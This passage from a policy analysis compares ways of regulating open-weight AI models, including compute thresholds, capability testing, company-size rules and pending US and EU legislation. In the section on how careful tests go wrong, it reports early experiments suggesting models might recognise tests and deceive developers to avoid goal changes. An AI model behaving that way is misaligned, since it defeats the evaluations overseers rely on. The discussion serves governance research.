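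The July version would have overridden the closely related laws in California, New York and Illinois. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte is not a formal sponsor of the new version. According to Hashim and colleagues, the revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place and sets no binding federal safety standards.

### Proposals to approve or block releases

The two newest proposals go further. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. This would be harder on open weights than on closed services, because the regulator could not license open weights on the condition that the developer monitor customers or fix faults later. It would have to refuse the licence unless it was confident in the model itself.

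Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies deployed them or used them internally. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block those that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models took against other people. The Act's effect on open-weight developers would depend largely on whether they remained liable after someone else altered the model.

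The SAFE AI Act would have the government test models before deployment. The sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), describes penalties and emergency powers but does not mention open weights, so it is unclear whether a developer would need a second test before publishing the weights of a model already on sale. Most of the act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, but the emergency powers would apply almost immediately.

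In September, senators were also negotiating a broader bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state laws and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Other members of Congress want more open models. *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026) describes legislation to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

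### Three developers under the same laws

Three hypothetical developers show how much the choice of threshold matters. Each plans to publish its weights under a licence that meets the EU's definition of open source. One is a start-up that earns $30 million a year. Another is a large firm that earns $20 billion a year and spends heavily on AI. The third is a foreign laboratory that has used efficient methods to build a model almost as capable as the best closed ones.

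| | Start-up, 4 × 10^25 FLOP | Large firm, 2 × 10^26 FLOP | Foreign laboratory, 8 × 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Systemic-risk duties | Systemic-risk duties | Copyright policy and data summary, unless the Commission designates the model |
| California | No duties under SB 53 | All duties under SB 53 | No duties under SB 53 |
| New York and Illinois | No duties under RAISE or SB 315 | Full duties, including an audit in Illinois | No duties under RAISE or SB 315 |
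| FRONTIER Act, July version | No duties | Duties of the top tier | No duties |

**The start-up** must test its model and reduce systemic risks under EU law, but it has no obligations under the American frontier laws. Training the model took about as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B, and renting the chips would have cost about $28 million at Clark's 2024 prices. The European Commission could fine the start-up up to €15 million, about half its yearly revenue, but must keep fines proportionate.

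The start-up can try to persuade the Commission that its model poses no systemic risk, and it has a reasonable case if many stronger open models are already available. It must still notify the Commission, and it must meet the duties unless the Commission agrees. It could also try to keep its model out of the EU. Under the guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU and another company builds the model into a product sold there, the other company takes on the developer's duties.

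**The large firm** comes under every regime, but none of the laws in force would automatically stop it from publishing. In California, it must have and follow a safety framework, and summarise its risk assessments when it releases the weights. After release, it must report critical incidents it discovers, but it may never hear about an incident on a private machine.

The EU could fine the firm up to $600 million, while California could fine it at most $1 million for a single violation, or 0.005% of its yearly revenue. A fine that small would hardly influence the firm's decision to publish, though the publicity might. If the MONITOR Act became law, the firm would instead need permission to publish, and the regulator's decision would matter more than fines.

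**The foreign laboratory** has the lightest duties, even though its model may be the most dangerous of the three relative to its training compute. The duties are light because the model is below the state laws' threshold of 10^26 operations, not because the laboratory is foreign. An American company with the same model would have no more duties under those laws, and a foreign company with a model above the threshold could have many.

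Only EU law provides a way to impose systemic-risk duties on this model. The Commission could designate it based on its benchmark results, and the laboratory would then lose the open-source exemption. But designation takes evidence and time, and the laboratory may have published the weights by then. In the United States, the July version of the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department raise the compute threshold as technology improved, but not lower it to cover this model.

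## Does training compute still indicate what an open model can do?

The foreign laboratory in that example is invented, but several real models fit the example. Among models of the same age and kind, more training compute usually means more ability. The link is much weaker across years, developers and training methods, and compute has predicted ability poorly for the open-weight models that matter most in this dispute.

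### Strong open models below both thresholds

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is a mixture of experts that uses 37 billion parameters on each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

DeepSeek-V3's training compute is about a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of the 10^26 FLOP in the American state laws. DeepSeek made R1, which unsettled policymakers in Washington in January 2025, by giving V3 more post-training. Epoch AI puts the May 2025 version of R1 at 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP, also well below both thresholds.

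DeepSeek was not unusual. By Epoch's estimates, seven Chinese open-weight models released between May 2025 and January 2026 took between 4.0 and 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP each. The highest figure belongs to Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, one of the strongest open models of early 2026. Epoch also scores models on an index that combines many benchmarks, on which 8 points is roughly the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5:

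| Model | Released | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Closed | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126.0 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Closed | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | Open | 4.9 × 10^24 | 140.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Open | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |

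Kimi K2.5 did about as well as Grok 4 with roughly 1/86 of the compute. Epoch AI's *AI Models* labels Kimi's compute estimate "likely", which means it could be off by a factor of 10, and Grok 4's "speculative", which means it could be off by a factor of 30. Both estimates would have to be badly wrong, in opposite directions, for Kimi to have used as much compute as Grok.

Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion parameters, far more than K2.5, and its training compute may be above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If Moonshot trained it on 30 trillion tokens, for example, it would need only about 56 billion active parameters, less than 2% of the total, to cross the threshold.

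### Better algorithms and better data

A developer that finds a more efficient network design or cleaner training text needs fewer operations to reach the same ability, and so does anyone who copies the improvement. A threshold fixed at 10^25 FLOP therefore lets more capable models through each year, even if nobody is trying to avoid it.

Estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given ability falls range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year. Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) cites a finding of about threefold. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho guesses tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gets 16- to 60-fold by tracking the model that reaches each level of ability with the least compute.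 Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds about 1.6-fold when data and model size stay fixed.

The table applies these rates to an ability that takes 10^25 FLOP today:

| Yearly fall | Source | FLOP needed after one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | Gundlach | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^24 |
| 3-fold | Barnett | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 10-fold | Ho | 10^24 | 10^22 |
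| 60-fold | MIRI's upper figure | 1.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^19 |

The last row cannot be a guide to the long run, since one H100 chip could perform 4.6 × 10^19 FLOP in about 16 hours at the speed Clark assumed. But even at the lowest rate, a developer could use a quarter of the compute to match a model that had just crossed the European threshold three years earlier.

Ho thinks most of the gain comes from better data, including text that other models wrote. Part of the gain depends on scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. The innovations they tested in small models explained less than a tenfold gain, and others from the literature explained less than another tenfold. Much of the remainder appeared only as models grew. In one comparison that Ho reproduces, the design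 behind today's language models was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16.

This finding supports compute thresholds, because a developer with little compute gets less out of the same idea. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, one ten-millionth of the EU's threshold, so applying the finding to models near that threshold requires a large extrapolation.

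Regulators can do little to slow these discoveries by restricting large training runs. Barnett examined 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated that researchers could have developed about half of them with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, a model from 2019.

### Distillation

Distillation can save most of the compute a model would otherwise need. DistilBERT, an early example that Ho describes, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) puts the usual saving at up to about tenfold.

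One proposal is for regulators to count the compute that distillation saves. A student model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP could then count as 2 × 10^25 and come under the EU's heavier duties. The adjustment makes sense in principle, but it would mostly affect developers who admit to distillation, because those who distil a rival's model without permission have a strong reason to hide it.

Distillation is especially useful to open-weight developers because many of them are short of compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as Z.ai and MiniMax combined. That shortage is also the most likely reason so many Chinese models fall below 10^25 FLOP. Pistillo and Villalobos quote the legal scholar Sandra Wachter's warning that thresholds give developers an incentive to stay under them without making their models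 safer. Some developers could do this, but the Chinese developers had little choice about using less compute.

### More post-training

Reasoning models such as R1 acquire much of their skill after pretraining, by practising on problems whose answers a program can check. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* finds that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models without this training improved by only 6 points a year. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5 because it put more post-training into a smaller model.

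The EU counts post-training compute towards its threshold. But an operation can now add much more ability at one stage of training than at another, and the total does not show how a developer divided operations between stages. A rule that counted only pretraining would miss more. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a developer that keeps a model just under such a threshold and then trains it much further. They would count fine-tuning once it exceeded 15% of the original compute. The May 2025 version of R1 would probably meet that test, since its total compute is about a fifth higher than V3's, but it would still be far below either threshold.

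### More computation for each answer

A model can also do better if it works longer on a question, by writing out more reasoning or by making many attempts and keeping the best one. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times as much computation per answer can make up for about 100 times less training computation. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP might then perform like one trained with 10^26. They think even larger trade-offs are possible for mathematics and coding.

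Someone has to pay for the extra computation each time. DeepSeek V4-Pro solved short hacking tasks for $0.28 each in AISI's tests, so a thousandfold increase in computation would raise the price to $280. A criminal might pay that for a working exploit, though it is far too much for writing spam. The developer of a closed model can limit how long it works on a request, but anyone with a model's weights can run it for as long as they can pay. A regulator who assesses a model before release cannot know how much computation its users will buy.

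### Small models built for one job

The best-documented harm from open weights is sexual images of real people, which can be made with models trained on far less compute than frontier models. No current threshold would cover these models. Epoch AI notes that Stable Diffusion 3, a well-known image generator, took less than 10^23 FLOP to train, under a hundredth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25. Epoch's search found no image model above that threshold.

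A developer can also add a narrow skill to a language model with little additional compute. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, Google's mathematics model Minerva improved greatly through fine-tuning that used less than 10% of its original compute. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, give specialised small models as one reason why the EU should reconsider its compute thresholds. Amazon and Microsoft supported their project, but the technical point is sound.

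The lower threshold for biological models in Biden's order was a partial remedy, but such a rule helps only with dangers its writers have thought of.

### Hooker's critique, two years later

Sara Hooker made several of these points in a July 2024 paper, shortly before the first reasoning models appeared. Pistillo and Villalobos quote her objection that many improvements are "completely ignored by compute thresholds since they don't contribute to training FLOP". According to *Beyond Training*, she also argued that the relationship between compute and risk is unstable, and that risk does not always rise with compute.

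Her first objection has held up well. Letting a model reason longer when it is used has become a normal way to improve its performance, and the legal thresholds still exclude it.

The evidence on her second point is more mixed. Epoch tried to estimate the training compute of ordinary language models from their benchmark scores alone, using models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. Its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, across models whose training compute varied about 50-fold. Compute and measured ability were therefore closely linked for models of that generation. But Epoch did not trust the method for reasoning models, because the extra computation they do when used might change the relationship.

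Training compute may have become a less reliable indicator of what a model can do. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet testers did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some people suspect that xAI lacked its rivals' algorithmic improvements.

Hooker's critique therefore fits the models of 2026 better than those of 2024. Compute probably still matters, since the amount used for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and developers would hardly keep paying for it if they got nothing in return. Benchmark scores don't settle Hooker's claims about risk, which also depends on who uses a model and what defences they face.

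### How many models exceed the thresholds

Counts of models above a compute threshold differ because developers rarely publish their training compute and the lists end at different dates. Pistillo and Villalobos, using Epoch's data from December 2024, found about 20 models above 10^25 FLOP and none above 10^26. Epoch's later list, which runs to about the middle of 2025, has 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that might be. Epoch considers only nine of the 33 estimates highly precise. The list includes a few open-weight models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, but most are closed.

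Epoch estimates that three models have reached 10^26: Grok 3, the first to do so, Grok 4 and, much less certainly, Claude Opus 4. Newer closed models have probably reached it too, but Epoch gives no compute figure for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. For 2027, it projected about 10 in its slower scenario and about 80 in its faster one, so the number a regulator should plan for is very uncertain.

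This growth adds to the pressure from France, Germany and others on the European Commission to raise its threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a proposal by Erben and colleagues to move the threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically. Bertuzzi reported in July 2025 that the Commission could raise the threshold itself through secondary legislation, and preferred to keep the change separate from the effort to simplify EU digital law. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which came into force in July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, but the threshold for models is still 10^25.

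Raising it to 10^26 would take Llama 3.1 405B off the list. It would do nothing to bring in Kimi K2.5 or DeepSeek-V3.2.

### Mistakes in both directions

A compute threshold can cover a model that adds no danger and miss one that does. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, is above the EU's threshold because it took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If OpenAI published its weights now, they would add very little risk, since far stronger open models are already available. One of these, Kimi K2.5, scores 22 points higher than GPT-4 on Epoch's index but is below the threshold.

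Moving the threshold cannot fix both mistakes. It would have to be above 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to leave out GPT-4, but below 5.8 × 10^24 to cover Kimi K2.5. Any threshold low enough to cover Kimi K2.5 also covers GPT-4 and many other models that newer ones have overtaken.

Regulating a harmless model by mistake is easier to correct than missing a dangerous one. A developer whose harmless model crosses the European threshold must pay for tests and paperwork, but it can ask the Commission to lift the extra duties. If a dangerous open model stays under the threshold, its developer may publish the weights before any regulator has looked at them, and publication can't be undone. For open weights, this favors a low threshold with light duties, provided that the regulator has enough staff to handle the models above it.

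### Can a developer hide a large training run?

So far the developers have obeyed the rules as written, but a developer could also break them by training a large model in secret. This used to look impractical because the chips in a training run had to exchange data constantly over very fast connections. The developer therefore needed one huge data centre, which satellites and electricity records could reveal.

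Newer methods need much less communication. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, then sends a compressed summary of what changed. The system averages the summaries, updates every copy and repeats.

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated how far a well-funded developer could take this. The study, published in May, assumes a strict rule that other researchers have proposed, under which anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips must register it. The developer stays below that limit at every site, links the sites with ordinary 100-megabit internet connections and has up to two years. Rahman's cheapest set-ups were:

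| Training compute (FLOP) | Sites | Cost of hardware | Compute that would give an equally good model in one efficient data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25, as for Llama 3.1 405B | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The last column shows how inefficient the method becomes. Copies of the model diverge when they train separately, and the small sites lack the memory for a model of the ideal size. A developer that spent $3.8 billion to pass 10^26 FLOP in secret would get a model that an ordinary data centre could match using about as much compute as it took to train GPT-4.

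These simulations go well beyond anything built so far. The largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Rahman based the main efficiency figures on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, then extrapolated to up to 250 times as many. Rahman also assumes that the developer can find enough fresh text for the largest runs. Rahman thinks it is safe to conclude that developers could cross the existing thresholds this way, but considers the exact figures beyond 10^26 very uncertain.

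I find the result more worrying for a future ban on large training runs than for current laws. California's disclosure law carries a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, and nobody would buy $3.8 billion of hidden hardware to escape it. Reaching 10^25 FLOP this way costs about three times as much as in one data centre, or roughly $20 million more. Most developers would find it cheaper to do the tests the EU requires. Rahman agrees that the extra cost is unattractive at present.

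Secret training also makes little sense for a developer that plans to publish the weights under its own name. A regulator could estimate the compute from the published files and the number of training tokens, and the developer could lie about the tokens much more easily than it could scatter chips over thousands of sites.

For governments that want to stop hidden runs, Rahman recommends registering chips, rewarding whistleblowers and limiting a site's memory as well as its speed. Monitoring internet traffic would probably fail, because each site in the 10^25 case needs less than 40 megabits per second, which the developer could disguise as ordinary household use.

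### What supporters of thresholds reply

A regulator can keep changing the threshold, as the AI Act requires, but the Commission would first have to choose what to keep constant. To cover the same level of ability, it would have to divide the threshold by about three each year, on the estimate Barnett cites, which would take it from 10^25 to 3.7 × 10^23 after three years. Epoch counted at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 by May 2025, so such a threshold could cover hundreds of models.

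To cover only the frontier, the Commission would instead have to raise the threshold about fivefold a year. After three years, it would be 1.25 × 10^27, more than twice the estimated training compute of Grok 4. The thresholds under the two policies would then differ by a factor of more than 3,000. Regular updates are sensible, but they cannot both keep the number of covered models small and catch every model with a given ability.

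The Commission can partly fill the gap by designating smaller models, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, so efficient training alone need not exempt a model like Kimi K2.5. But as with the hypothetical foreign laboratory, the weights may be public before the Commission has the evidence it needs.

The best argument for a compute threshold is that the first model to reach a new ability has usually been a large one. Distillation needs a capable teacher model, and many algorithmic gains seem to grow with scale. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 158.2 on Epoch's index, while Kimi K2.6, the best-scoring open model released that month, scored 151.6. Regulators can therefore use a threshold to identify the models where new dangers are likely to appear first, even if the largest model, such as Grok 4, is not always the most capable.

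The important date for open weights is when the first downloadable model reaches a given ability. Open models have been getting there four to seven months after the first closed model, and by then may take much less compute to train than the closed model did. If regulators tested the large closed model when it appeared, they could use those months to decide what to look for in the smaller open models that follow.

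## Would capability tests or company-size rules work better?

Compute thresholds miss many of the strongest open models, so some people propose other ways to choose which models or developers to regulate. One is to test what capable models can do before release. Another is to put duties on every developer above a certain size, whatever it builds. Testing comes closest to measuring the danger itself, but it is difficult. Company size is easy to measure, but a rule based on it could miss a dangerous model built by a small laboratory.

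### Anthropic's call for mandatory tests

In Dario Amodei's July 2026 statement rejecting a ban on open weights, Anthropic asked for mandatory pre-release tests of all "sufficiently capable" models, open and closed. The tests would cover cyber risks, biological risks and alignment risks, which come from a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. Amodei thinks tests should settle whether open models are more dangerous, and whether new training methods can make them safer. He adds that testing would have to be global to work, and that China might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest.

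Capability testing is attractive because a harmless open model would pass and its developer could publish it. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's commentary *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) says that testing above a capability threshold is easier to justify in law than a rule based on openness, because regulators generally care about foreseeable harm.

Amodei did not say what level of capability would make testing compulsory, who would do the testing, or what would happen to a model that failed. The last omission matters most for open weights. If a closed model fails, its developer can add filters or restrict who uses it. The developer of an open model can only retrain it or keep the weights private, so enforcing the test could amount to a ban on publishing that model.

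A month earlier, the *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) had proposed rules for developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would hire an independent evaluator and test their models for four risks: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that worsens the other three. A government agency might fine a developer that deployed a model with poorly controlled risks, or stop it from deploying more models until it fixed the problem. Anthropic offers these penalties as options and suggests that governments could start with something lighter.

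The framework does not mention open weights, and it fits them badly. The evaluator would review the developer's latest risk report, which is due every six months, so the review might come after the weights were public. Blocking the developer's next model would then do nothing about the one already released. The framework also covers less than "all sufficiently capable models", since a developer whose largest model was Kimi K2.5 would probably be exempt however much money it made.

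One provision would help by requiring covered developers to publish a new account of a model's abilities and tests if they deploy it with much weaker safeguards than an earlier model of similar ability. Publishing the weights of a model previously available only as a service would probably trigger this requirement.

### Who tests, and who can stop a release?

Leading AI companies disagree about how much power the tester should have. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes Amodei as wanting a federal agency that could block releases from its first day. Under OpenAI's weaker blueprint of June 2026, the US government's testing centre, CAISI, would have to evaluate frontier models before release but could not block them (Khan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

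A developer can still restrict access to a closed model after a late warning, but a late warning about an open model mostly helps potential victims prepare. Under OpenAI's plan, a staff shortage at CAISI could therefore be enough to allow the release of a dangerous open model. Khan also points out that there are no agreed methods for measuring some of the risks on OpenAI's list, including loss of control.

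In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposes a standards body that the industry pays for and the government oversees, like the one that regulates American stockbrokers. Developers would at first submit their models for testing voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body would eventually write its own secret tests, so that developers could not train their models on the questions. The rules could apply to open and closed models from any country.

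A tester that depends on the industry for money may be reluctant to fail its products. Nader Henein, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, thinks self-regulation "is not viable" because of such conflicts (Fortune, 2026). To address these conflicts, Anthropic's framework suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, and that developers could pay into a common fund. Khan thinks the government could do the testing itself, perhaps faster and more independently, since there are only about five frontier labs. The number of labs to test would grow if the tests also had to cover every developer of strong open models.

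### What a fair test of open weights includes

A test of open weights has to examine what an attacker could turn the model into, which takes at least these steps:

1. Describe the attacker, including their skill, money and time.
2. Work out what that attacker can already do with existing models and other tools.
3. Set the level of danger that would stop publication before seeing any results.
4. Remove the model's refusals and test it without outside filters.
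5. Fine-tune it for the harmful task, using as much data and computing power as the attacker could get, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.
6. Give it good tools and as many attempts as the attacker could afford.
7. Test whether people do better with the model than without it.
8. Add a margin for later improvements, and keep the weights private until the results are in.

Developers often neglect the first step. Zhang examined the safety policies of twelve developers and found that Cohere, Naver and Nvidia did not describe an attacker. Others used phrases such as "low-skilled actor" without defining them. The AI company Magic was more precise. One of its danger levels was a model that would give a malicious person a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure if that person had the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing. A tester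 can design an experiment around that description. Major open-weight developers, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have mostly not published such descriptions, although they have the least control over who uses their models.

The number of attempts matters because a tester may stop long before an attacker would. A model that succeeds at a task 2% of the time has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts, but an 87% chance in a hundred.

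Tests with people can show whether the model makes a difference. Zhang describes a trial from March 2026 in which novices answered questions related to biological weapons. Those who could use several leading language models were about four times as accurate as those who had only internet search. The early 2024 trials had found no significant benefit. However, the models in the 2026 trial included closed ones such as OpenAI's o3, and the tasks measured knowledge, not laboratory skill.

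The margin for later improvements is the hardest part to get right. Testers could measure how much a model's score rises with better tools or ten times as many attempts, and require the score to be at least that far below the limit. If the developer sold access for a few months first, the testers could repeat the test with the newest tools just before the weights were published. Even then, the margin would be partly a guess.

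### How a careful test can still go wrong

The most basic error is weak elicitation, or failing to bring out an ability the model has. The testers may lack expertise, use poor tools or stop too soon. Zhang cites RAND research which found that even small differences in participants' expertise and resources can greatly affect the results of biology tests. A pass therefore means little unless the testers report how hard they tried.

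Even extensive capability testing may not give a clear answer. In February 2026, after such testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" to develop weapons of mass destruction. It warned that ruling out the next level of danger might soon be difficult or impossible.

Regulators should decide in advance how to treat unclear results from capability tests. It may be reasonable to release a closed model after such a result and watch it carefully. The case for waiting is stronger for open weights, because their release is irreversible.

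A model might also recognise a test and behave differently during it. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, mention early experiments suggesting that sophisticated models might deceive their developers to avoid having their goals changed, though experts dispute what these experiments show about normal use. Fine-tuning a model to succeed at a task should make it harder for the model to hide that ability. Testing a model's behaviour, such as whether it respects limits when it works alone, is less useful for open-weight models because anyone can change that behaviour after release.

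The chance of missing a dangerous model also grows with the number of developers. Suppose ten developers are each about to publish a model with the same dangerous ability, and a test catches 90% of such models. If its errors are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one model gets through, and a single release would make the ability available to everyone. Testing would still be better than publishing all ten, and it might delay the first release, giving defenders time to prepare. But open models may need a more accurate test than closed ones.

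A test can also block a harmless model, for example if the tester treats textbook biology as dangerous knowledge. People then lose the model's benefits, though the developer can at least appeal and publish it later.

### The cost to small developers

Thorough testing is expensive. Epoch's Firefox work alone cost more than $100,000, and a full programme covering several risks, with human trials, would cost more. Khan compares the audits and tests in OpenAI's plan to a "tollbooth" that start-ups would reach just as they arrived at the frontier. Khan also notes that OpenAI does not specify who would pay.

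Amodei answered this criticism in August, claiming that Anthropic tries very hard to write proposals that slow frontier companies and favour smaller ones (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). Many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low training costs, and others exempt less capable models.

Exempting weak open-weight models spares most small developers from regulation at little risk, while exempting small companies also exempts any dangerous model that one of them builds.

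### The case for rules based on company size

Ball and Ramakrishnan think the law should focus on the companies that build the most powerful systems, an approach called entity-based regulation. Their sample rule would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. The duties could range from publishing information to undergoing constant inspections like those at nuclear power stations.

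Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that AI changes quickly, but they expect the list of leading companies to change much more slowly than the products those companies make. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small reasoning model that was better at coding than many leading models but almost certainly fell below the threshold in California's SB 1047. A rule based on company spending would already have covered OpenAI, without having to anticipate such a model.

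Supporters of company-size rules also point to dangers that do not come from any one model. A company might fail to protect a secret training method, hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, or use a risky model internally without telling anyone. A size rule can cover all of these dangers. It also avoids arguments about how much a developer must alter a model before it counts as new, because the company can report on all its models at regular intervals.

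Their objection to capability triggers is more serious. If the law applied only to developers whose models had dangerous abilities, developers would have a reason not to test for those abilities. A company covered because of its size has the same duties whatever it finds.

A developer might try to avoid a company-size rule by splitting its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and employment law already have ways to treat connected companies as one, and that such splitting would be obvious in an industry with so few large developers.

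Part of their case for company-size rules is weaker for open weights. They compare AI companies to banks, whose products can become dangerous overnight if the company makes a mistake, and contrast both with drug makers. Regulators approve each drug because a drug that has left the factory does not usually become riskier through anything its maker does later. Published weights are more like drugs in this respect. Other people can alter them, but the developer's later conduct cannot make existing copies safer or more dangerous. This favours checking each open model before release, even if a size rule is better for supervising what happens inside the company.

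### What a size rule misses

A small or foreign laboratory can publish a dangerous model while spending far less than the largest companies. For example, Epoch used Z.ai's model GLM-5.3 to break into Firefox, and a spending threshold high enough to exempt start-ups might also have exempted Z.ai.

A company-size rule also does not cover people who modify someone else's model. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss, it imagined an attacker with a computing budget far below Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold.

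Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their rule could cover too little if dangerous abilities spread well beyond the leading companies. They suggest adding a separate size rule if only a few smaller firms build the risky models, and they also suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. For the wider problem, they admit that "we do not have any very good answer". They still think the largest developers would need special rules, because new dangers would appear at those companies first. This is a good reason to have a size rule, but not to rely on one for open weights. In hacking, at least, strong abilities have already spread to companies that spend far less than the biggest spenders.

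### Combining a filter with a test

A law can use one measure to determine which developers must test their models, then base any restrictions on the results. This answers much of Ball and Ramakrishnan's objection to capability triggers, because developers could not escape the law by refusing to test. Koessler and colleagues recommend this arrangement, with compute as the initial measure. Under such a law, a developer could publish a model that passed. If the result was unclear, the developer might have to sell access for a while and test again. If the model failed, the developer would have to retrain it or keep the weights private.

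A filter based on compute or spending would not require anyone to test an efficient model from a small laboratory. Hassabis proposes that the standards body set benchmark scores instead, and that any model reaching them count as frontier, whoever built it and however little compute it took. On Epoch's index, a cut-off of 145 would have included Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 but excluded GPT-4. No compute threshold can do that. Developers could try to score badly on purpose, but they also want to advertise high scores to customers, so a large gap between their test scores and advertised scores would look suspicious. A general index would miss a model that was good only at biology, so such narrow models would need their own tests.

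The US government's voluntary testing framework shows how much depends on the criteria for choosing which models to test. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported on 5 August that the framework would not apply to open-weight models. Eight days later, *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (PYMNTS, 2026) relayed a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include them once they reached frontier-level abilities. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News) found that the administration had not released the framework it finalised in August, so the public could not check what that level was.

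The main options compare as follows:

| Option | What it measures | When it is known | Whom it burdens | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Operations used in training | Roughly, before training | Developers of large models, including harmless ones | Efficient, distilled and specialised models |
| Capability test for every model | What the model can do, including after fine-tuning | After training | Every developer, and small ones most | Abilities that testers fail to bring out or that appear later |
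| Company-size rule | Revenue or spending | Each year, before any particular release | Large companies, even if their models are harmless | Dangerous models from small laboratories, and altered copies |
| Compute or spending, then a test | Size first, then dangerous abilities | In two stages, with early notice | Large developers, with the strictest limits on dangerous models | Anything below the filter, and errors in the test |
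| General benchmarks, then a test | Overall ability first, then dangerous abilities | In two stages, both after training | Developers of strong models, whatever their size | Narrow models, and errors in the test |

A law could also combine several filters, and its scope would depend on whether a developer must meet all of them or just one. Anthropic's June framework applies only to developers that meet both a compute threshold and a revenue or spending threshold, so each one excludes some developers. For open weights, it would be safer to test any model that met at least one condition. A compute threshold would give regulators early notice of the largest models, and benchmark scores would catch strong models trained with less compute. More models would need testing, but regulators could shorten the tests for any that were clearly weaker than models already available to download.

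## Can a government control weights that anyone, anywhere, can publish?

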